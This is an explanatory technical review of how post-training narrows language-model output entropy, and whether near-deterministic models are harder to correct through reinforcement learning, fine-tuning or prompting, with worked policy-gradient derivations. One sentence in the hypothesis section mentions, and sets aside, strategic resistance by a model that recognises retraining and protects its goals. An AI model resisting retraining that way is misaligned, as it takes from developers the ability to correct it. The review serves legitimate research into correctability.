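# Are near-deterministic language models harder to correct?

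## What does it mean for a model to be near-deterministic, and to be correctable?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. After its initial training on web pages, books and code, it usually spreads probability over many possible continuations. The further training that turns it into a chatbot or a coding agent narrows that spread, sometimes until one continuation has nearly all the probability. The model is then near-deterministic, meaning that it gives much the same answer each time it receives the same request. Developers often want this consistency, but they also keep changing models after release, and a model with almost no probability left for any other answer may not change as readily as one that still has some.

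### Probability and entropy

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A sampling program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

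A user can make any model give nearly the same output each time it gets the same prompt, by always taking the most probable token or by dividing the logits by a small number (a low "temperature") before the softmax. This is a setting of the sampling program, which the user can change back. Here, "near-deterministic" describes a model whose weights make its outputs nearly the same even at temperature 1, where the program leaves the logits as they are.

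Entropy puts a number on the spread. For a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

and because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. If they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33 nats. At 0.999 and 0.001 it is about 0.008 nats, some forty times lower. A fair coin has 0.69 nats, and complete certainty has zero.

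Entropy is easier to picture if we raise *e* to its power, which gives the effective number of equally likely options. This is 2 for the coin, 1.4 for the 0.9 answer and 1.01 for the 0.999 answer. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) extended this to whole answers by first averaging the entropy over tokens, and called the result the branching factor. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the chat versions had branching factors two to five times lower than the models they started from. At the first few tokens of an answer, the drop could be as large as 12 to 1.2.

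A long text can still vary when the entropy per token is low, because the entropies of successive tokens add up. A thousand tokens at 0.01 nats each have a total entropy of 10 nats, the same as a choice among about 22,000 equally likely texts.

### From base model to assistant

Most models reach this state in stages. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, distinguishes pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next in a huge body of text. It produces the base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the same kind of loss on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president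 of the United States in 2006. A base model would continue the sentence, while the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B replies with a full sentence naming George W. Bush and adds the dates of both terms.

The alignment stage trains the model on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a second network trained on human comparisons, this is called RL from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers instead, and a popular method called GRPO then scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling or a scoring network. Many developers add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures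 how far the new distribution has moved from an older one, often the base model's.

The order and number of these stages keep changing. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the 2022 recipe as SFT, then a reward model, then RL. By 2024 open developers had settled on SFT, DPO and RL with checkable rewards, and in 2025 large-scale RL became central. In 2026 several developers train many specialist models and then distil them into one. A modern model therefore goes through many rounds of training, each starting from a model that earlier rounds have already narrowed. If narrowing does slow learning, developers will run into the problem during training, long before anyone asks them to correct a released product.

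### Mode collapse

Entropy collapse occurs when a policy's entropy falls steeply to a very low level during training. Its visible counterpart is mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on one or a few typical answers where many would be valid. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes everyday examples, such as chatbots that keep rhyming after being asked for unrhymed verse, or that cannot produce a random number.

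The random-number example comes from Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, with the fine-tuned text-davinci-002. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favoured 97. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 tended to give one template answer, saying that there is no one answer. A reader who reran the question got the template only about 36% of the time, so the collapse was less complete than it looked. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

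The post originally attributed mode collapse in text-davinci-002, the best-known example, to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, explaining that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. According to OpenAI's index of models, the method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* drew the same contrast between this model and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to the mode collapse in text-davinci-002, since the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models and nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained those.

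In early 2023, other forum members tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003 and saw no collapse onto 97. On some prompts, they found higher entropy in the RLHF model than in the base model. Sceptics replied that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. They pointed to an anecdote about an OpenAI model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text, until every story ended in a wedding party. Such a model might have high next-token entropy even though its stories all end the same way.

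Later measurements support the sceptics on this point. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through successive checkpoints (saved copies of its weights). They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used a separate network to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished versions, while variety of wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

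Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, drew the same distinction using a different method. They had a language model label generated stories by location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then computed the entropy of the labels. Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied with size among instruction-tuned models under nearly every prompting method they tried.

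A model that can produce only one text can express only one meaning, but a model that can produce many texts may make the same point in all of them. High entropy per token is therefore weak evidence that a model can express different meanings.

A model's certainty also varies from one point in a text to another. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, as it worked on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, roughly as certain as the 0.999 answer above. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two words. The near-certain tokens mostly completed a word, a line of code or a formula. Uncertain ones such as "however" or "suppose" tended to open a new step, and Wang and colleagues describe them as forks in the reasoning. This description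 may overstate their role. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than a tenth of high-entropy tokens had any planning role, and that many of the rest only varied the phrasing or the calculation.

A model can be certain in one context and uncertain in another. In conversation, text-davinci-002 favoured 97, but it gave a nearly flat spread of numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session. Yang and colleagues could raise the branching factor partway through an answer by inserting unexpected text. Average entropy can therefore be high even when the model is almost fixed at the one decision a developer wants to change. It can also be low simply because the model spells words reliably.

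Concentration is not necessarily a fault. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the reasoning version was right 93% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct (pass@16) was between 94% and 97% for every version. Fine-tuning had mostly moved probability onto correct answers that the base model could already produce.

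### Changing a model after training

Developers sometimes need to change what a trained model does because they discover a fault late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such fault, a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored outputs with creature words more highly, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI relied on an instruction in the prompt for its coding product, Codex.

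Developers' intentions also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The additions included principles for users under 18 and guidance on responding to signs of delusion or mania. New laws can also change what a developer wants from a model, by forbidding an answer that was lawful when training ended. Chen and colleagues note that repeating pretraining costs too much for frequent updates, so developers usually have to modify the existing model.

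Correctability is how easily a developer can change a model's behaviour when the desired behaviour changes. Three tests measure it, matching the tools OpenAI had available. With further RL, the developer changes the reward and counts the training steps or sampled answers the model needs before its behaviour follows. With further SFT, the developer counts how many examples of the new behaviour the model needs. With prompting, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and measures how often the model follows an instruction, or a few examples, that goes against its default behaviour. This last property is also called steerability.

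A model may pass one of these tests and fail another, because SFT trains the model directly on the new answer, whereas RL can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it. A fine-tuned model may also end up ahead of a base model on a new task because it began ahead, so we should compare how much each improves with the same amount of training.

Researchers define plasticity, an older and more general idea, in the same way. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) treats loss of plasticity as a decline in a model's ability to improve on a new target under a fixed training budget. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) had already shown such a decline in standard networks that keep learning from changing data. Loss of plasticity is distinct from catastrophic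 forgetting, the sharp drop in performance on old tasks when a network trains on new ones, and a network can have either problem without the other. To be corrected, a model needs to learn the new behaviour and forget the specific old one while keeping its other abilities.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The weak form of the hypothesis is that collapse in a model correlates with slower change. If two models have similar ability but one has much lower entropy on the behaviour in question, the low-entropy model should need more training, or a more forceful prompt, to reach the same result. The weak form does not include strategic resistance, in which a model recognises that it is being retrained and acts to protect its present goals.

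The strong form of the claim is that low entropy itself causes the slow learning. This is much harder to establish, because long fine-tuning sharpens the output distribution but may also enlarge the weights or leave parts of the network inactive, and that damage could slow learning whatever the entropy. Raising the entropy while holding everything else fixed would distinguish the two explanations. The model should become easier to change if the strong form is right, but will learn as slowly as before if low entropy is only a symptom.

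## Why does fine-tuning concentrate a model's outputs?

Every training objective has an optimum, the output distribution that would score best on it. For SFT and RL as developers usually set them up, this optimum is much narrower than the base model's distribution. Training stops before reaching the optimum, but chance effects during training can also narrow a model further than the optimum requires.

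### The optimum of supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt x with example answer y, supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss −ln π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers y. If the dataset has only one answer for that prompt, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when that answer has probability 1. Every other answer then has probability 0, so the model's distribution over answers is a point mass, with zero entropy.

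*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the SFT loss equals the KL divergence between the dataset's distribution of answers and the model's, plus the entropy of the dataset's distribution. Training cannot change that entropy, so the best possible model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. For a prompt with ten equally common answers in the dataset, that model's answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, compared with zero for a prompt with only one answer. Pretraining uses the same loss, but web text continues similar passages in many different ways, which keeps the base model's outputs varied.

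Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name and the example answer is "Misty". The loss depends only on the probability of "Misty", so giving the remaining probability to "Felix" is scored no better than giving it to gibberish. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the loss for giving no credit to plausible alternatives, and *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that it makes the model converge quickly on the one labelled path. Training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 minus that token's probability. This push weakens as the model becomes more certain but never reverses, so with enough passes over the data the entropy on the training prompts tends towards zero.

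This argument does not cover prompts outside the dataset, where the effect depends on how the network generalises. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several models on several benchmarks and confirmed that the range of outputs narrows after SFT. They attribute the narrowing partly to the neglect of uncommon patterns in the fine-tuning data and partly to the model forgetting what it knew before.

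Collecting more answers per prompt helps only if the answers differ. Developers often generate SFT data with another model, the teacher, and the student then does best on the training objective by matching the teacher's distribution. If the teacher's answers to a prompt vary little, the student's will also vary little, however many answers the developer samples.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning

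RL without a penalty also has a collapsed optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the objective is the average reward of the model's answers. A model maximises this average by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and can spread it over several answers only if they tie for the highest reward. Neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration of the possible answers would prevent this.

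A KL penalty changes this optimum. Write π₀ for the base model, R(y) for the reward of answer y, and 1/β for the weight of the penalty, so that a larger β means a weaker pull towards the base model. The objective is then the average reward minus KL(π‖π₀)/β, and its optimum is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β R(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes (ln Z − KL(π‖π\*))/β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\* itself. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (They use β for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of the β here.)

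Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns 0.2 more reward. At β = 10, the optimum multiplies the base odds of 1.5 to 1 by e², or about 7.4, which raises the first answer's probability to about 92%. At β = 50, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.997%. The entropy falls from 0.67 nats in the base model to 0.29 at β = 10 and 0.0003 at β = 50. At β = 50, the base model's preference hardly matters, because the better-rewarded answer would get 99.99% even if it had started at 0.4.

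Common settings are far more extreme. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites a penalty weight of 0.001 as typical, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that setting, if two answers are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale rarely gives two of them exactly the same score, so the optimum is in effect a single answer.

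When a program marks answers as right or wrong, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the exponential factor cancels out of their odds. If one correct answer was fifteen times as likely as another in the base model, it remains fifteen times as likely in the optimum, whatever the strength of the penalty, β. The optimum removes the wrong answers and keeps the base model's spread over the right ones, so it is only as narrow as that spread, not a point mass.

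In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, only a limited range of β preserves variety. One group of answers earns a reward of 0.75 and another earns 1.0, but the base model makes the first group about 6.7 times as likely. The optimum gives the two groups equal probability at β ≈ 7.6, with the more familiar answers more likely below this value and the better-rewarded ones more likely above it. The two probabilities stay within a factor of three of each other only for β between about 3 and 12. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, which many researchers expected to preserve variety, changes the optimum but still does not raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

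GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. When they adjusted the reward so that the optimum included both numbers equally, many runs kept both, which supports their view that the choice of target matters. But the original equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds, so the runs that lost one number probably collapsed further than the optimum required.

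Huang and colleagues propose that this extra collapse comes from sampling noise. An ideal RL update with right-or-wrong rewards would preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers, but a real update uses a small random sample, which can shift them. Suppose a model gives heads and tails 50% each, and chance imbalance in one batch moves it to either 60–40 or 40–60. The two outcomes still average 50–50, but each has an entropy of 0.67 nats, down from 0.69. The next batch is sampled from the shifted model, and nothing in the training restores the original balance. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that a model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses entropy on average even when all answers earn the same reward, though a single step may raise it.

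### How entropy falls during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived an approximate formula for the change in entropy over one step of RL:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · A(a)).

Here a is a token, η is the learning rate, and A(a) is the advantage, which measures how much better the token's answer scored than the average for that prompt. The covariance is positive when the tokens with high advantages are mostly those that were already likely. Reinforcing a likely token lowers the entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. A capable model usually gets a question right by its most probable route, so most updates reinforce likely tokens. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy, stayed positive throughout, and was largest on easy prompts. This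 experimental check is important because the derivation assumes that every context has its own logits, whereas in a real network all contexts share the same weights.

Other experiments support the same explanation. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to overtraining on tokens the model has already mastered, and entropy rose when the training skipped those tokens. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) computes a score for each token that predicts whether reinforcing it will raise or lower entropy. Blocking the entropy-lowering updates from successful answers made entropy rise uncontrollably. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and it finished with an entropy of 0.015. Another copy,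 trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage, finished with an entropy of 0.88.

### Do models trade entropy for performance?

If RL improves a model mainly by reinforcing what it already tends to do, the gains might stop once the model has little entropy left to lose. Cui and colleagues tested this by training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 both figures were above 90%, so the last two-thirds of the training added less than 10% of the performance gain.

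They found that a simple curve fitted these runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls towards 1. At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. A model with entropy H can still gain a · (exp(H) − 1), which at 0.05 nats is only about 0.05a.

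Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy 200 steps later, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three different RL algorithms gave the same constants for Qwen2.5-7B. But Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups using different models or data had seen entropy behave differently.

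Jin and colleagues found that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an entropy of about 0.37 before training, and they added an entropy bonus whenever it dropped below that value. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, still rose from 10% to 34%. Ordinary GRPO reached between 29% and 31%, depending on its settings, while its entropy collapsed.

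However, keeping entropy from falling had only a small benefit. The run with the bonus averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% to 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. It did slightly worse on two benchmarks outside mathematics, at 18.0% compared with 19.0% to 21.1%. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by task. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, where lower entropy went with higher accuracy, but weak on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

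These results are compatible with the curve because Cui and colleagues fitted it to runs that used no method to keep entropy from falling. The ceiling seems to come from that way of training rather than from the model. A plateau also doesn't by itself show that entropy has run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits performance with an S-shaped curve that also levels off, but as a function of the amount of computation rather than entropy.

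Jin and colleagues identified three factors that govern how fast entropy falls:

- **Clipping thresholds.** GRPO ignores an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the answer was sampled. The usual upper limit is a 20% increase, which a rare token reaches after a tiny absolute gain. Raising the limit to 28% let rare but successful tokens keep growing, and entropy rose during training.
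- **Updates per batch.** Developers often split one batch of sampled answers into several updates, so the later ones use answers from a slightly outdated model. With one, two and four updates per batch, the final entropy was 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018. Under the raised clipping limit, extra updates made entropy rise faster instead, so they amplify whatever change is already under way.
- **Variety of training data.** Entropy ended lower when the researchers used fewer problems, and in most cases lower still when they chose problems that resembled one another. About 600 problems were nevertheless enough to match the accuracy from 17,000.

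Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger in runs with lower entropy. A model can therefore become nearly certain of a mistake that its developer will later want to correct.

### Which stage of training loses the variety?

Earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which tracked a series of models through a controlled pipeline, found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of token predictions and of whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues could compare the stages in more detail because the developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from three separate training routes. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between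 answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety came during SFT, on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two teacher models, as expected from the SFT optimum when the data is narrow. The Instruct model's SFT data came from more sources, and a larger share of its loss came during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little variety left to remove from the Think model because the preferred and rejected answers were already similar. Turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the narrowing is in the weights.

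RL appears to reduce variety only slightly on average in this table, but its effect differs widely between models and tasks. On school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's variety during RL alone. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, so they may have kept some of their variety because they learned little. Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning, so their figures do not contradict the steep falls in entropy per token that Cui and colleagues saw during RL.

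Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate this from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% did.

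The Instruct route's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. That checkpoint had already collapsed, and training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The −38 in the table is therefore the loss that remained after this partial recovery.

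## Why might a near-deterministic model be hard to change with rewards?

RL can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so a developer who wants to replace the model's usual answer with one it almost never gives will have few good answers to reward. Researchers can calculate how much this slows learning in an idealised model, and a few experiments test whether the same slowdown occurs in real networks.

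### How rewards change logits

Take a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer a has its own logit θ(a), which softmax converts into a probability π(a), and earns a reward r(a). The model's average reward is

J = π(1)r(1) + π(2)r(2) + …

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)). This probability comes from the other answers, so each π(b) falls at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying every rate by the reward of the answer concerned and adding up the results gives

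∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − J) = π(a) · A(a),

where A(a) is the answer's advantage over the average.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) points out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero, whether the policy is good or bad. A rare answer may have a large advantage, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by the answer's tiny probability. The usual answer has a probability near 1, so its reward is close to the average reward and its advantage is close to zero.

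### Reversing a preference

Suppose a model chooses between an old answer and a new one, which has probability q. The developer changes the reward so that the new answer earns 1 and the old one earns 0. Only the gap z between the two logits matters here, with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the average reward is simply q. If training moves z smoothly at a rate equal to the gradient, then

dz/dt = q(1 − q).

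Since q changes at q(1 − q) times the rate of z, dq/dt = q²(1 − q)². Integrating from the starting value of q up to one half gives the time until the model is as likely to give the new answer as the old one:

T(RL) = 1/q − 1/(1 − q) + 2 ln((1 − q)/q).

Supervised training on the new answer minimises −ln q instead. This moves z at the rate 1 − q, without the extra factor of q, and the time becomes

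T(SFT) = 2 − 1/(1 − q) + ln((1 − q)/q).

| Starting probability of the new answer | Entropy (nats) | Time with RL | Time with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Lowering the starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 makes RL about 76 times slower, but SFT only 2.6 times slower. When RL starts at 0.001, nearly 90% of the 1,013 units pass before the new answer reaches a probability of 0.01, and the climb from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only the last 13. A developer watching the average reward would see almost no change for most of the run, and might well give up before the sudden rise.

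RL is slower because its average update weights the new answer by how often the model gives it. A single rewarded sample of the new answer moves the logit gap almost as much as a supervised example would, so the obstacle is specific to learning from the model's own samples. If a developer can write the new answer, the same model learns it quickly through SFT. SFT still has to close a wider logit gap in the more certain model (6.9 instead of 2.2), but the gap grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

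Punishing the old answer has the same problem. If the model almost always gives that answer, the average reward is almost exactly the answer's own reward, however low the developer sets it, so subtracting the average still leaves an advantage close to zero. Even without the subtraction, a penalty of 1 on a sampled old answer would move z by only q, because softmax probabilities barely change with the logits when one answer is close to certain.

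Low entropy matters here only indirectly, by making every answer except the most likely one rare. If a distribution has entropy H, its most likely answer has a probability of at least e⁻ᴴ, so at 0.008 nats all the other answers together have a probability of at most 0.8%. A high-entropy model would also learn slowly if it spread its probability evenly over a thousand answers and only one was right, because the right answer would still be rare.

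### Groups that carry no signal

These times assume that training follows the exact average gradient, but a real RL run estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When q is 0.1, a GRPO group of eight has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including the new answer at least once. When q is 0.001, the chance is 0.8%, or about one group in 125. In the other groups, every answer earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

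Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, worked out how much signal to expect. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If a share s of a group of g answers is right, the variance of the rewards within the group is s(1 − s), or s − s². The average of s is p, and the average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance,

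p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

With eight answers per group, this is 0.22 at p = 0.5, 0.079 at p = 0.1 and 0.0009 at p = 0.001.

A group carries no signal if its answers are all wrong or all right. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ, where p is the chance that an answer is right and g is the number of answers in the group. For groups of eight, this probability exceeds one half when p is below 0.083, and one of Aphale and Liu's heavily fine-tuned models fell below that level during RL. It also exceeds one half when p is above 0.917, but by then the model has little left to learn. Doubling the group size only about halves the lower threshold, to 0.042 for 16 answers and 0.021 for 32. If p is 0.001, a developer would need groups of nearly 700 answers for half of the groups to carry any signal.

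The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Aphale and Liu also apply it to a model's average success rate over many prompts, which understates how many groups carry no signal when the model is near-deterministic. For example, a model that is always right on a fifth of the prompts and always wrong on the rest has an average success rate of 0.2. For that rate, the formula predicts that 17% of groups carry no signal, but the true figure is 100%.

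### Slow escape with exact gradients

Drawing more samples would bring the estimate closer to the exact gradient, but even training with the exact gradient can be very slow. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a softmax policy trained this way converges to the best policy if training covers every situation. They gave no bound on how long this takes, and conjectured that the time could grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

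*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on how far the average reward falls short of the best possible after t training steps. The bound is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. If c is 0.1, the bound is 100/t, and if c is 0.001, it is 1,000,000/t. The true shortfall can be much smaller than the bound, but an example in the same paper shows that the starting point matters a great deal.

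The example has three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run the model started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, and it was close to the best policy after 100 steps. In another run it started with 1%, 5% and 94%. It first came to favor the second-best answer, then needed more than 7,000 steps to move on to the best one. Both starting points have the same entropy, 0.25 nats, but they divide the remaining 6% differently between the two better answers, so entropy alone cannot predict how long a model takes to change.

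In an experiment with five possible answers, Mei and colleagues found a starting point from which the model stayed near an inferior answer for about 8 million steps. Adding an entropy bonus to the reward made learning much faster. The bonus changes the gradient itself. It cannot have worked by helping the model discover answers it had never tried, because the experiment used exact gradients. The bonus also shifts the optimum slightly, so that worse answers keep some probability.

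In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) explain why a model can get stuck near an inferior answer, an effect they call self-trapping. With the same three rewards, suppose the model now gives the second-best answer 94% of the time, the best 1% and the worst 5%. The average reward is 0.861. The best answer has an advantage of 0.139, but its push, which is its advantage times its probability, is only 0.0014. The second-best answer also has a positive advantage, 0.039, because the worst answer lowers the average, and its push is 0.037. Its logit therefore rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, and the best answer loses probability even though it earns the most.

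This trap occurs only when another answer is worse than the favourite. In the two-answer reversal, the old answer always scores below the average, so its logit only falls. The times in the table above are therefore too short for tasks where the model can also make worse mistakes than the one the developer is trying to correct.

Mei and Osband's remedy, the delightful policy gradient, gives each sampled answer a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the product of the answer's advantage and its surprisal, −ln π(a), which is large for rare answers. A rare success keeps nearly its full effect on the update, while a rare failure has almost none and so barely raises the favourite's probability. The limiting version discards every answer with a negative advantage. For that version, they prove that the time to leave the region around an inferior answer grows only with the logarithm of the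 ratio of the favourite's probability to the best answer's.

However, their bound also divides by the total probability of all answers other than the favourite, which is tiny for a near-deterministic model, so the bound is still very large. Discarding the negative advantages stops worse answers from reinforcing the favourite, but it does not make rare answers more common. In the two-answer reversal, it leaves the early push on the new answer almost unchanged.

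Ignoring rare failures also has a drawback. Mei and Osband construct a case in which a single parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other, so the model should never take it. The ordinary policy gradient learns this, but the limiting version of the remedy settles at a probability of one in eleven because it discards the penalty. A developer correcting a rare but serious fault could have the same problem.

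### Tasks that change after training

Correcting a released model most resembles changing the task after a policy has settled. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in small RL problems in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. They call a policy saturated when it has put nearly all its probability on a few actions. They show that when a policy is saturated on one inferior action, the usual gradient estimate has an average and a variance that are both close to zero, so random fluctuations in the reward cannot move the policy away from that action.

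The usual policy-gradient estimate subtracts a baseline, which is a running estimate of the average reward, from the reward and uses the difference to adjust the logits of all the actions. The sampled action's logit changes by this difference times 1 minus the action's probability, which is almost nothing when the action is nearly certain. Garg and colleagues change only the sampled action's logit, by the full difference. The two estimates agree on average if the baseline is accurate, but with theirs, a policy that almost always picks one action can start picking others in two ways. Noise in the reward makes the favoured action's logit drift randomly, sometimes low enough for other actions to appear. If the baseline is too high, that logit falls steadily.

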